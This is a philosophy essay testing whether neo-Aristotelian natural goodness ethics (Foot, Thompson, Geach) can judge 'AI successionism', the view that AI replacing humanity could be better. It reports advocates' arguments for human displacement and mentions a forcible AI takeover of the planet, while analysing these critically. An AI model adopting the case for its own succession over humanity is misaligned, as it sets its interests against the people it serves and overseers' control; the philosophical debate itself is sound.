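# Natural goodness and the replacement of humanity: can an ethics relative to the human species judge a world of AI successors?

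## Life forms and natural goodness

Neo-Aristotelian naturalism is the view in moral philosophy that living things are good or defective by the standard of their own kind, and that moral virtue is this same sort of goodness in human beings. An oak with deep, sturdy roots, for example, is to that extent a good oak. Philippa Foot, Michael Thompson and Rosalind Hursthouse developed the view, mostly in the 1990s and 2000s, from Aristotle and the work of Elizabeth Anscombe. Over roughly the same period, others, many of them computer scientists, came to argue that artificial intelligence could replace humanity and that the world could be better for it, in which case the replacement could be right. This is the succession claim. Neo-Aristotelian naturalism may not answer this claim as easily as it seems to, because a standard that belongs to one species may not apply to a world from which that species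 has gone.

### The succession claim and its advocates

The idea predates the current AI boom. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a "postbiological" future in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes his description of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward), holds that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that people should not resist.

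In May 2026 the journalist Sigal Samuel wrote about these people under a fairly new label, AI successionists, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The previous September she had attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, organised by the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, who wants humanity to build what he calls a worthy successor. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* gives his definition of this as a being that surpasses humanity as a whole in capability, intelligence, power to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". By "subsequently" he seems to mean that moral value comes along with capability. In his New York speech he argued, more appealingly, that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that now carries it. If AI could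 carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss no human can imagine, he argued, then humans should let it.

Samuel reports loud applause and an audience that included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. She concludes that the view is no longer fringe. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, though, and she found that the guests' opinions varied. Some wanted to improve the human species, some wanted to merge with machines, and one researcher at a large AI company told her it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

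Vox recounts that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who in 2022 founded effective accelerationism, a movement for building advanced AI as fast as possible, has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Musk may since have changed his view. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the critic Émile Torres reproduces a post of 5 October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers naturally took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans, but he did not write what should become of the bootloader afterwards.

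Press reports tend to run several views together. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, repeats a label from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, the "cheerful apocalyptics", for people who would accept subjugation, replacement or extinction by AI, which are different outcomes. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates those who want autonomous machines to displace humanity from those who want to become machines themselves, by merging with them or uploading their minds. Torres also separates replacement from coexistence between the new beings and humans, though Torres thinks coexistence would not last. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule over humans permanently. He does not prefer this outcome, but he fears it less than everyone's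 death. His view is resignation to losing control, not a belief that the world would be better without humans.

In "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (*Bioethics*, 2017), Derek Shiller argues that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures. He starts from a premise that most people would accept about climate policy or public debt, that if we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, we have strong moral reason to do it. He adds that it may soon be possible to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose, and that they could have better lives than ours. The surprising step is that "future generations" no longer have to be human. The premise sounds like a duty to our grandchildren, but the conclusion requires a duty to make the world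 as good as possible, whoever lives in it.

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a friendlier view of artificial heirs without ranking any worlds. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He then argues that "descendant" is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, in which DNA is only one way of passing on traits. Since humans have long evolved mainly through culture, and advanced AIs take in nearly everything in our culture that they can, he concludes that they are literally our descendants. The definition may well be sound, but it doesn't supply a reason for action. The tendency to indulge descendants is a fact about evolved creatures, and someone could still ask whether to indulge this descendant.

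Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This reply is a little weak as it stands, because Faggella could agree and add that the successors would be valuable to themselves, and that there would be more of them. Foot and Thompson may offer a firmer way to tie the goodness of a human life to the kind of being that lives it.

### What a life form is

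Thompson, who studied with Foot, begins by asking what it takes to see something as alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) works through his example of eating. Suppose that an organism takes in some material and then goes on living. To call this eating, we have to suppose that the material normally nourishes creatures of this kind, and that the organism absorbs it in order to draw nourishment from it. Otherwise, the material only got inside the organism and kept it alive by accident. The same goes for breathing, growing and flowering. A trash heap grows in a sense, but nothing can go wrong with its growth. To tell whether a new swelling on a fern is part of its growth or a blight, we need some idea of how ferns live.

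Thompson calls this background the life form, meaning the characteristic way of living of a kind of organism. He holds, as a point of logic, that nobody can represent an individual as living without bringing it under some life form, even if they conceive that form vaguely or mistakenly. This is as true of the first or last member of a kind as of any other.

Thompson calls the sentences that describe a life form natural-historical judgments, or Aristotelian categoricals. They are the kind of sentence heard in nature documentaries, such as "the rabbit eats plants" or "the Asian elephant has four legs". Lott (2018) explains in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* that they are general without meaning "all" or "most". "The Asian elephant has four legs" does not imply that Annie, a particular Asian elephant, has four legs. It does not even imply that any elephant now alive has four, since a disease might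 have destroyed the legs of every one of them.

The tadpole makes the contrast with statistics sharper. The judgment "the tadpole becomes a frog" describes how tadpoles live, even though most of them die within weeks. Growing legs, losing the tail and leaving the water are stages of one life, each making the next possible. Being eaten by a fish interrupts that life, however often it happens. A natural history, in Thompson's sense, is an ordered system of such judgments that describes how creatures of a given kind live.

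A description of a life form rests partly on observation, though not on counting. Observers look for how a creature's parts and activities fit together into a life, and they can get this wrong, for example by taking every tadpole for a small fish. Philosophers of biology dispute whether this picture is compatible with evolutionary theory, in which species vary and change and selection operates regardless of the good of the individual.

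### From a life form to a verdict

Foot's contribution was to see that evaluations follow from these judgments. Her book *Natural Goodness* (2001) has several examples from plants and animals, among them an owl's eyesight. She begins with the life cycle of the kind, which for plants and animals comes down to keeping alive and reproducing. Then she asks how this particular kind manages it. Owls hunt at night, so they have to find prey in very little light. That yields a norm, namely that an owl should be able to see in the dark. Finally she holds one bird up to the norm:

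- The owl sees in the dark.
- This bird is an owl, and it cannot see in the dark.
- So this bird is defective in its sight.

The top line has to be a natural-historical judgment, one that describes how owls live, for the conclusion to be that the blind owl has a defect. If the line meant that all owls see in the dark, the blind owl would refute it. If it meant that most do, it would follow only that this bird is unusual, and an unusual bird can be a better one. The verdict does not depend on anyone's preferences. The owl has no owner who wanted a night hunter, and its blindness would still be a defect if every human being disliked owls.

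Whether something is good in this sense always depends on the kind of living thing being judged. A mole rat lives underground and doesn't need an owl's eyes. Lott says that "good" here must always be indexed to a kind, as in good eyes in a mole rat or proper flowering in a marigold. Foot calls this natural goodness and its opposite natural defect, and she holds that only living things and their parts, characteristics and operations have it.

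For Foot, a feature of a plant or animal species sets a norm for its members only if it plays a part, directly or indirectly, in how that species survives or reproduces. Finding food, defending the nest and growing roots pass this test. The blue patch on a blue tit's head does not, so Foot denies that a blue tit without one is defective, because it can still live a blue tit's life. Nor is a tree defective if its leaves don't rustle. A drab tail is a defect in a peacock, however, because the tail helps him get a mate. Foot needs a test like this, which admits much ordinary knowledge about species but excludes mere regularities.

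Natural goodness differs from luck or advantage. In an example of Foot's, the swiftest deer runs ahead of the herd and falls into a hunter's trap, but its speed was still a good quality in a deer. Lott distinguishes three expressions. The good *of* a deer is the characteristic life of deer. A deer is good *as* a deer when it has the capacities for that life. Something is good *for* a deer when it furthers or sustains that life. Some readers conclude from Foot's example that being a good deer is good for the deer only as a matter of odds. Lott thinks this misses how the three notions are connected, since the trap is bad for the deer precisely because it stops the deer from living as deer do or damages its capacity to.

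Lott then tries the idea on harder cases. Wolves in a zoo get food without the danger of hunting. He says this is good for them because the food lets their organs work as a wolf's organs should, though losing the hunt is still a loss. Elk are a more difficult case. Bulls fight over the harem in the autumn rut, often with injuries and sometimes with deaths, so elk might seem better off with a safer way of breeding, even if they had to give up their characteristic way of life. Lott replies that injury, for an elk, just is damage to an elk's capacities, so even this thought judges elk by their own form of life. The safer arrangement would appeal to us only so far as it let elk carry on with the rest of elk life. This reply is strong when the proposed change is small. If the change left nothing recognisable as elk life, that standard would be gone too, and it would be unclear what "better off"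 meant. Human beings considering a successor are in a similar position.

### What good hangs on

A blind owl is defective, but no one blames it, and its defect gives nobody a reason to do anything. To connect natural defects like this one to moral defects like injustice, Foot uses an idea that Anscombe revived from Aristotle. In one of the several senses of "necessary" that Aristotle distinguishes, a thing is necessary because, and so far as, some good cannot come about without it. Foot calls this an Aristotelian necessity. Plants need water, and birds need to build nests. Wolves need to hunt in packs because of their prey and their abilities, though a different predator might not.

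Anscombe's own example was the practice of making promises. Human beings constantly need to get one another to do things, often far in the future, that the other person sees no benefit in doing. Force works poorly and only at close range, and affection and authority influence only some people. Promising avoids these limits by letting people bind themselves by giving their word, and a great deal of human good depends on it, from harvests and trade to the care of children after their parents die. So keeping promises is necessary for human beings in the way that hunting in packs is necessary for wolves.

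A trait can be necessary to a species even if some of its members do well without it. Foot imagines a wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt. She counts it defective as a wolf, even though it may well eat better than the others. The human counterpart is a person who benefits from other people's good faith but shows none. Foot can therefore call injustice a defect without having to prove that it never benefits the unjust person.

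Foot also wants her account to cover promises that seem harmless to break. She borrows a story about the explorer Miklouho-Maclay, whose servant had entered his service on condition that no one would ever photograph him. One day the servant was asleep and the explorer badly wanted a picture for his collection. Nobody would have known, but he did not take it. It is hard to see what harm the photograph would have done. Foot answers that it matters in human life that people can trust one another and, at some basic level, respect one another, and that a man who would take the picture lacks something human beings need in each other. A reader may feel that the argument has become less biological at this point. The good that such promises serve is partly that of living among people who would not take the picture, and one must already care about that kind of life to see it as a need.

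### From roots to the will

Foot admits a large difference between human beings and other animals. Animals go for the good things they see, she writes, while "human beings go for what they see as good". People can ask whether something is worth having and act on the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot speaks of a "sea change" here. Because human beings act for reasons, one can judge how well they do so, and Foot takes moral evaluation to be this kind of judgment. A vice is a defect of the will, in which a cruel or dishonest person fails to respond properly to certain reasons. Unlike an owl's blindness, which simply befalls it, a defect of will belongs to the agent, so others can hold the agent to account.

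Foot changed her mind twice about what makes something a reason to act. In the late 1950s she argued that everyone has reason to be just, because the virtues benefit whoever has them, much as everyone has reason to keep their hands and eyes uninjured. In 1972, in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives", she gave that up and compared morality with etiquette, arguing that moral demands apply to everybody but give reasons only to people who care about what morality protects. By *Natural Goodness* she thought she had been relying on a bad theory of reasons, on which all reasons derive from desires or interests. Warren Quinn had pointed out that on such a theory a person with vile desires is rational in pursuing them efficiently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that practical rationality is an excellence.

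Foot's late essay "Rationality and Goodness" (2004) centers on a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than join the SS. He wanted to live, and dying did not serve his interests. Foot says that if a theory of rationality makes his choice look doubtful, that counts against the theory. On her view, human beings reason well when they consider what human beings need, including justice and charity, along with their own interests, wishes, family and friends. Moral considerations do not always outweigh other reasons, and someone may break a trivial promise to take a chance they have long hoped for. But a person who gives moral considerations no weight reasons badly as a human being.

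Foot thus takes the structure of her argument from plants and animals, but not the content of the human standard. She writes that an inability to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that choosing to have no children is not thereby a defective choice, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that readers who take her to measure virtue by survival and reproduction are misreading her. People may rationally choose or decline survival and reproduction, and justice can require them to give up either.

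This spares Foot from having to say that nuns and childless couples are defective in the way a blind owl is, which few people would accept. But it also means that, while the owl's norms come from a life cycle anyone can observe, human norms come from a conception of a good human life that one can criticise only by ethical reflection. Lott takes this to mean that ethics is autonomous on Foot's view, that is, irreducible to any other subject. Parisa Moosavi replies that the view is still naturalism, since ethical reflection tracks the goodness of a living thing that happens to have practical reason. Moosavi seems right to call it naturalism, but on either reading one cannot work out from the biology of *Homo sapiens* what human beings ought to do about their own future.

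Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), published two years before Foot's book, makes the standard more definite. She sets out four ends that good traits serve in social animals, including the continuance of the species, and asks whether the human virtues serve them as well. One could use these ends as a checklist to test a particular character trait. Thompson's essay "The Representation of Life" (1995), which he later reworked in *Life and Action* (2008), gives the account of life forms that is the logical groundwork for both Foot and Hursthouse. Foot moves from life forms to goodness, and from there to the will.

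### Where the two positions meet

Shiller's argument requires that one world can be better than another even when different kinds of beings live in them. On the natural goodness view, a thing is good as an owl or as a human being. If "good" always works this way, as an attributive adjective whose sense depends on its noun, there may be no such thing as the better world that succession is supposed to bring about.

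If an ethics of natural goodness does not judge worlds, then people who stopped caring whether humanity continued would not be making the world worse, and any fault would have to lie in them. Foot has said that a person may decline to have children without any defect of will. It does not follow that everyone may, or that a generation may build its own replacement and step aside. Do human beings have a reason to keep their species going, and does that reason come from their life form?

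The answer may depend on whether the virtues bind us as human beings or as rational beings who happen to be human. Foot ties good practical reasoning to what humans need, which suggests that justice is a human excellence, as night vision is an excellence of owls. Yet she also places moral goodness in the will, and a being that is not human might have a will and act for reasons. If justice is an excellence of any such being, an artificial successor could be just, perhaps more reliably than we are, and Faggella's case would be stronger than it looks when judged by the human form of life.

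## The view that no world is simply better than another

Shiller asks his readers to compare a world of human beings with a world of artificial creatures who have better lives, and to bring about the better of the two. Some philosophers, including Foot, doubt that this comparison can be made. They think that calling one whole world "better" than another has no clear meaning until someone adds what it is better for, or better as. They do not claim that the human world is better. If they are right, the succession claim is incomplete rather than false.

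### The red book and the big flea

The British logician Peter Geach, Anscombe's husband, began *Good and Evil* (1956) with a point about adjectives. A red book is a book and is red, so, since books are physical objects, a red book is a red physical object. The same reasoning fails for "big". Fleas are animals, but a big flea is not a big animal, because how large a thing must be to count as big depends on the noun. So "x is a big flea" can't be split into "x is a flea" and "x is big".

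Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive, and he claims that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. This is fairly easy to see for "bad", since food supports life but bad food may not, just as a forged banknote lacks what banknotes normally have. For "good" he gives the example of a distant car. One person can see that it is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, so together they know that it is a red car. Two people could not learn that it is a good car by one finding out that it is a car and the other that it is good. Geach concludes that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad". When "good" stands alone, the listener supplies a noun. "Seggie is good" might mean that Seggie is a good man or a good deer-stalker, and someone who doesn't know whether Seggie is a man, a dog or a Highland stream cannot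 follow the conversation.

Geach argues that "good" has a single meaning, even though a good knife and a good stomach have almost nothing in common. He compares it to "square of". The square of 2 is the double of 2, and the square of 3 is the triple of 3, yet "square of" does not mean "double of" in one place and "triple of" in another. It has one meaning, which gives a definite result once someone supplies a number, and "good" gives a definite result once someone supplies a kind. Nieswandt (2018), in *Grammar and Function*, puts this in terms of norms. Someone who calls Bess a good burglar, perhaps because she is unusually quiet and quick, is applying the norm of burgling, not a standard that belongs to the word "good" itself.

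Geach's main opponents, of whom G. E. Moore was the best known, granted all this about ordinary speech. But they held that "good" has another, more important use in sentences like "pleasure is good", where it names a simple property that no one can define and that natural science does not study. Geach complains that nobody has explained what a "non-natural" property is, and that giving more examples of a peculiar use of a word does not explain that use.

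The step that matters most for the succession claim comes late in the paper, where Geach says that people can sensibly call a human act good or bad, but not an event, because "event" is "too empty a word" to supply a standard. His example is the murder of Julius Caesar. It was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, and it was also a good or bad act by the men who killed him. Geach thinks it is senseless to ask whether, apart from all this, it was a good or bad event.

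Geach shows that "good" is often attributive, but his examples do not establish that it always is. Some adjectives have both attributive and non-attributive uses. A man can be a famous philatelist without being famous, if only other stamp collectors have heard of him, while Muhammad Ali is simply famous. Critics of Geach have long replied that "good" might have both uses too.

### A good state of affairs, within benevolence

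In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), Foot asks why people keep returning to consequentialism, the view that one ought to do whatever produces the best outcome, when it seems to permit terrible things, such as killing one innocent person to save several others. Her answer is that they can't resist the thought that it is never right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Someone who accepts this thought, and also accepts that five deaths are a worse state of affairs than one, has to explain why anyone should refuse to kill one person to save five. Most opponents of consequentialism accept the ranking and look for something strong enough to outweigh it. Foot instead asks what "a better state of affairs" means.

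Foot had long been suspicious of evaluations made without a context that gives them sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her early view that nobody can judge something good unless it is a proper object of the word, and her example of a man who thinks it his duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour. In *Natural Goodness* she describes holding up a scrap of torn paper before an audience and asking whether it was good. When she offered to pass it round for a better look, they laughed. Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, reports a conversation of September 2002 in which Foot said she could not get her "feet on the ground" with ideas like the best state of affairs or "good" in the abstract, though virtues and vices made sense to her.

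Foot does not ban the phrase, however. She gives it a place within the virtue of benevolence, the disposition to wish other people well and to help them. Suppose a volunteer in a flood can take her boat to a roof with five people on it or to a roof with one, and has no special duty to any of them. Benevolence favours the five, and it makes sense for the volunteer to call saving them the better outcome, meaning that it is what someone who cares about people would want here. Now suppose she could save the five only by killing a bystander. Justice forbids that, and on Foot's view benevolence applies only within the limits that justice sets. Foot holds that there is no standpoint outside all the virtues from which the volunteer could judge that the killing leads to the best outcome and then treat justice as an obstacle to it.

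Foot told Voorhoeve that a right is a much stronger claim than "You should help me!", and that one argues for it by pointing to the good that depends on it. Society depends on certain requirements being strict, she said, such as the requirement not to kill someone and take their tools. Nobody has a right not to be annoyed, because not being annoyed isn't that important in human life. This argument, like her account of promises, grounds justice in human needs, and it doesn't require a ranking of outcomes. It leaves some hard questions about the boundary between what justice forbids and what benevolence may pursue, and Foot admitted in the same conversation that she had thought less than she should have about political philosophy.

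### Two other routes to the same conclusion

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Normativity* (2008) turns Geach's test into a general rule. An adjective is predicative if, whenever it applies to something as a member of one kind, it must also apply to that thing as a member of any other kind it belongs to. "Good" is not predicative, because a good tennis player who also plays chess may be a bad chess player. Thomson infers that there is no property of being good, only many properties of being good in some way. She gives the example of a grocer who points to a melon and tells a shopper, "That one's good." If the shopper asked whether he meant that it was a good melon, it would be astonishing for him to answer that he had no idea about that, and meant only that it was a good thing.

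Thomson also distinguishes kinds that set a standard for their members, which she calls goodness-fixing, from kinds that do not. Understanding what a spade is requires knowing that it is for digging, which tells us roughly what a good spade is like. Knowing what mud is doesn't tell us what good mud would be, although mud can be good for making bricks or for a hippopotamus to bathe in. Living things seem to belong to goodness-fixing kinds, if Foot and Thompson are right about life forms, but possible worlds seem more like mud in this respect.

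In *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), Richard Kraut, a critic of Geach's grammatical argument, is willing to grant that "good, period" makes sense. He objects that being good, period, gives nobody a reason to do anything. A person has reason to stop smoking because smoking is bad for him, and it is hard to see what further reason he would get from learning that his illness would also be bad, period. Kraut thinks that what is good or bad *for* someone can fill the role that philosophers have given to absolute goodness. His position is in one respect more robust than Geach's, because someone unconvinced by arguments about adjectives can still accept it. But it can be disputed in every case where people seem to value something that is good for no one, and it does not by itself settle whose good counts.

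### An argument that plain goodness does not exist

Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, try to close the gap that Geach left, and they reach the same conclusion as he did by a different route. They don't assume that "good" is always attributive. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that there is such a property as plain goodness, and then derive a contradiction:

1. If the property exists, people can think about it.
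2. If they can think about it, they can express it by saying, and literally meaning, something like "pleasure is good".
3. If "good" can express it in that sentence, it can also express it when a noun follows, as in "pleasure is a good sensation".
4. But "good" followed by a noun never expresses it.

It follows that the property doesn't exist, and that no one can have a duty to produce more of it.

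Most of the dispute is likely to be about the last two steps. Almotahari and Hosein support the move from "good" alone to "good" with a noun by looking at how other adjectives behave. "KITT is black" and "KITT is a black car" use "black" in the same way. Even "famous" can keep its plain meaning before a noun. If Roger Federer plays chess as a hobby, someone could point at him and say, "That guy is a famous chess player, though of course he's not famous for his chess." The remark would be odd but true, because it means that he is famous and that he plays chess.

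They then apply the same test to "good". Tomás de Torquemada, the Grand Inquisitor of fifteenth-century Spain, was a good professional torturer, but even if he also played chess, it doesn't follow on any reading that he was a good chess player. Pain is a good source of creativity, and pain is a sensation, but nobody would conclude that pain is a good sensation. That one has a headache is a good excuse to leave a party, and it is also a state of affairs, but it doesn't follow that it is a good state of affairs. If "good" had a plain sense that could appear before a noun, these inferences should be valid on some reading, as similar inferences are with "famous". Adding a qualification doesn't help, because "He was a good chess player, though not good as a chess player" sounds like a contradiction.

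Almotahari and Hosein address one apparent exception. If several tennis players have cheated and people are discussing whether any of them are decent, "Federer is a good tennis player" could mean that he plays tennis and is a morally good person. If he also plays chess, he is a good chess player in the same sense. But this sense applies only to persons, and consequentialists want to call pleasures and outcomes good too.

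The evidence is Almotahari and Hosein's own sense of what sounds right, and that of an unstated number of informants. The examples are persuasive, but a defender of plain goodness could say that when a noun follows "good", speakers apply the noun's own standard so readily that they never hear any other meaning. This wouldn't happen with "famous", because few nouns come with a standard of fame. If so, "good" alone could still express plain goodness, and the step to reject would be the one from "good" alone to "good" with a noun. Almotahari and Hosein also concede that they have no fully satisfying account of what people mean when they say that falling in love for the first time was good.

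Another reply is to invent a new word. The philosopher Richard Arneson notes that Einstein needed new concepts for his physics, and sees no reason why a moral theorist may not coin "good*" for plain goodness. Almotahari and Hosein answer that ordinary people had no name for the Higgs boson because nobody comes across one in daily life. Plain goodness, however, is supposed to be a property of pleasure, knowledge and love that everyone encounters and acts on, so it would be very strange if no language had a word for it. This answer seems right as far as it goes, since Faggella also thinks that his audience already understands what makes consciousness precious.

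### Adding "world" or "outcome"

Most consequentialists today would say that they never needed plain goodness. They rank outcomes, or possible worlds, and tell people to bring about the highest-ranked one available. Almotahari and Hosein argue that "good world" still relies on plain goodness, even though it has a noun as "good melon" does, because some nouns add nothing to the adjective. A famous imam may be famous as an imam, but a "famous thing" is only something famous, since there is no distinctively thing-like way of being famous. They argue that "possible world", "state of affairs", "outcome" and "situation" also add nothing. If it is scary that God doesn't exist, then it is a scary possibility that God doesn't exist, and the word "possibility" adds no new standard of scariness. So in "a good possible world", "good" can have only its plain meaning, and if the earlier argument is sound,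 there is no such meaning.

Even if there were such a thing as being good as a possible world, Almotahari and Hosein doubt that it could rank worlds. The tennis champion Pete Sampras was more famous as a tennis player than the novelist David Foster Wallace, but neither was more famous than the other "as an object". Likewise, one world doesn't seem to be better than another at being a way things could have been. They also ask why, even if some worlds were better in this respect, anyone should care more about that than about whether a world is good for its diversity of species or as an example of what humanity can achieve.

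Geach was not entirely consistent about worlds. In a footnote near the end of *Good and Evil*, he remarks that we should expect a good world from a good Creator. Perhaps he was thinking of the world as something made, which we can judge as a piece of work. But the standard for a piece of work depends on its maker's purpose, and people who disagree about succession disagree about that purpose.

A successionist could stop calling a world of successors "better" and say instead that it *ought to be*. Geach also had an argument against this, which Nieswandt explains with a lunch invitation. If logicians say "it ought to be the case that A invites B to lunch", they seem to require both that A invite B and that B accept. But A may owe B an invitation while B, who is much richer, ought not to let A pay. Geach concluded that an obligation always belongs to somebody, and that attaching it to a situation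 causes confusion. Likewise, even if some engineers had a duty to build artificial successors, it would not follow that everyone else had a duty to step aside for them.

### What is left of the succession claim

Someone who says that a world of artificial successors would be better may mean several things, and some of them survive these arguments.

They may mean that it would be better *for someone*. It would hardly be better for the people whom the successors displaced, unless their lives were very bad. Would it be better for the successors? According to one strict view that Almotahari and Hosein mention, a world is better for people only if some are better off in it and nobody is worse off. But this view compares how the same inhabitants fare in two worlds, and succession changes the inhabitants. To get round this, a successionist can add up the benefits to everyone who would exist in each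 world, but the result depends heavily on who counts as "everyone". The two worlds may rank in opposite orders depending on whether we count people or sentient beings, and the grammar of "good for" does not determine which to count. Page's accusation of speciesism against Musk would come up again here.

Even if the sum came out in favour of the successors, it would lack the authority that plain goodness was supposed to have. Almotahari and Hosein imagine five people starving in a boat, one of whom could save the other four by letting them eat him. Even if this would be better for the group, it isn't odd for him to say that he isn't required to do it, or to say that the starving four may not kill a sixth person for food. But it does sound odd to say that an act would make the world better, all things considered, and that one ought not to do it. This may be why successionists prefer to talk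 about the world, since the claim that succession would be better for the successors invites the reply that it would not be better for us.

Perhaps the claim is that successors would be better *as* something. They could be better mathematicians, better at surviving in space, and perhaps more just. It wouldn't follow that a world containing them was a better world, any more than a good tennis player must be a good chess player. Faggella's phrase "a worthy successor" likewise describes how well something would fill the position of successor. Geach observed that calling a thing a good such-and-such normally affects people's choices only if they want a such-and-such. A commando leader recruiting burglars would want a good burglar, but most people wouldn't. So a list of the qualities of a worthy successor may be accurate and still give no reason to want a successor. Geach thought there was one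 exception. Everybody has to choose how to act, so no one can be indifferent to whether an act of theirs is a good human act. The people building AI systems could therefore ask whether replacing humanity would be a good thing for human beings to *do*, which is a question about their own actions rather than about which world is better.

On Foot's reading, the claim would be about what a benevolent person would wish for. This is probably the most sympathetic reading, because Faggella's speech about bliss does appeal to generosity. A benevolent person would be glad if artificial beings who already existed were happy. It is less clear that benevolence includes wishing for new beings to exist in order to increase happiness, or favouring them over the people who are already here. Justice also takes priority over benevolence. If the successors or their makers took the planet by force, it would be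 Foot's case of killing someone and taking their tools, on a much larger scale. If people simply chose to have no more children and left their resources to machines, it is harder to identify an injustice, and Foot's account of benevolence would not settle the matter.

Finally, a successionist could stop talking about goodness and say that there should be as much consciousness as possible, or as much pleasure. Almotahari and Hosein accept that a theory of this sort avoids their argument, because it requires only pleasure and a way of adding it up. In this form the succession claim is clear but much less compelling, because the successionist can no longer treat a refusal as a strange preference for the worse over the better, and someone may reasonably ask why anyone should aim to increase the total.

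### If no world is better, none is worse

The argument also applies to opponents of succession. Suppose that humanity died out and nothing took its place. Following Geach on Caesar, we could say that if a catastrophe was the cause, it was a bad thing to happen to the people who died in it. Humanity's end may have been a good thing for the animals people would have eaten. If someone brought it about on purpose, that was a monstrous act. But it would make no sense to ask whether the end of humanity was a bad event, or whether it left the universe worse than before.

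This matters most when nobody is wronged. Suppose that over several centuries people freely had fewer and fewer children, until the last of them died peacefully in old age. People who think extinction would be uniquely terrible often point to all the later lives that would never happen. Without plain goodness, it is hard to say what kind of loss this is. It is not obviously a loss to the people who never come to exist, because there are no such people, and it makes no sense to call it a loss to the universe. On this view, the world would be no worse if Faggella's torch went out in this way.

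The view gives strong grounds for opposing a violent replacement of humanity, but rather weak grounds for opposing a peaceful one. Killing and dispossessing people is unjust, and no promise of a better world could excuse it. If a generation peacefully decided to leave everything to its machines, an opponent could not say that the result would be worse. The opponent would have to find fault with the decision itself, and people may have reasons to keep humanity going that don't depend on ranking worlds.

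Almotahari and Hosein expect some readers to find their conclusion so obviously false that they will treat the argument as a puzzle with a hidden mistake. The peaceful extinction case makes that reaction easier to understand, because many people feel sure that a universe with no one left in it would be worse, and they may well be more certain of this than of any claim about how adjectives work.

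## The view that whole worlds can be compared

People sometimes say that nothing could be worse than the destruction of the human race in a nuclear war, and they seem to mean more than that it would be bad for the victims. Charles Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), lists a similar remark among the ordinary sentences that Geach would have to call senseless. Pigden rejects the claim that only philosophers talk this way, since such sentences are also heard from pulpits, in political debates and at self-development seminars. If these sentences make sense, Shiller's claim that artificial creatures could make a better world probably does too.

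This does not put Pigden on Shiller's side. He is an error theorist, so he thinks moral judgements are mostly false because they ascribe properties that nothing has. But a judgement has to mean something before it can be false, so he needs Geach to be wrong about "good".

### An evil missile that works well

Pigden's main example is a nuclear missile. Someone may think it is evil and also an excellent missile. Geach has to find a noun that supplies the standard for "evil". It can't be "missile" or "weapon", because the thing is very good at being those. "Artifact" gives either no standard or one of efficiency, which the missile meets. Pigden also considers "peace-keeping device", since people often defend nuclear missiles in those terms and this one might be bad at keeping the peace. He answers that failing to keep the peace would be one reason to think the missile bad, but that it isn't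 all people mean by calling it bad.

Geach could reply that the speaker is really condemning the acts of building the missile or threatening others with it, and he allows that human acts can be good or bad. This is a natural reading of the example, but the reply would not cover something bad that nobody caused.

Geach's test still seems to count against Pigden, because someone who knows that a thing is bad and that it is a missile can't conclude that it is a bad missile. Pigden accepts this but thinks it happens because "bad" has two uses, and listeners expect the one that takes its standard from the noun when the word stands next to a noun. If the critic called it a bad missile, people would think it couldn't fly straight. Almotahari and Hosein tried to block this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, last revised 2025), Poppy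 Mankowitz (2024) argues that the linguistic evidence counts against Geach. On her account, "good" has a moral and a non-moral sense, and the moral sense is not relative to any kind, standard or end. So the linguistic evidence alone seems unlikely to end the dispute.

Geach's better objection was that if "good" had two unrelated senses, like "bank", it would be a strange coincidence for other languages to have the same ambiguity. Pigden answers with a definition that covers both uses. A thing is a good X if it meets the requirements on Xs to a high or at least satisfactory degree. A good fly-spray kills flies and doesn't harm people. Putting "thing" in place of "X" gives the plain use. A financier who calls a counter-revolution a good thing means that it meets his requirements. When Moore's followers call something good, they mean that it meets requirements that don't come from anyone in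 particular.

Pigden finds the plain use of "good" even in *1066 and All That* (1930), W. C. Sellar and R. J. Yeatman's parody of school history. There a Good King can be a Bad Man, and there are also Good Things, which tend to be events that contribute to liberty and democracy, or to Britain's being Top Nation. This shows that people evaluate events without feeling the need for a noun. But the schoolteachers being parodied are applying a standard, and it is clearly their own. Pigden himself thinks the idea of requirements that belong to nobody is intelligible, but that no such requirements exist. On his account, then, the succession claim has a clear meaning but is false, unless its advocates can say whose requirements the better world would meet.

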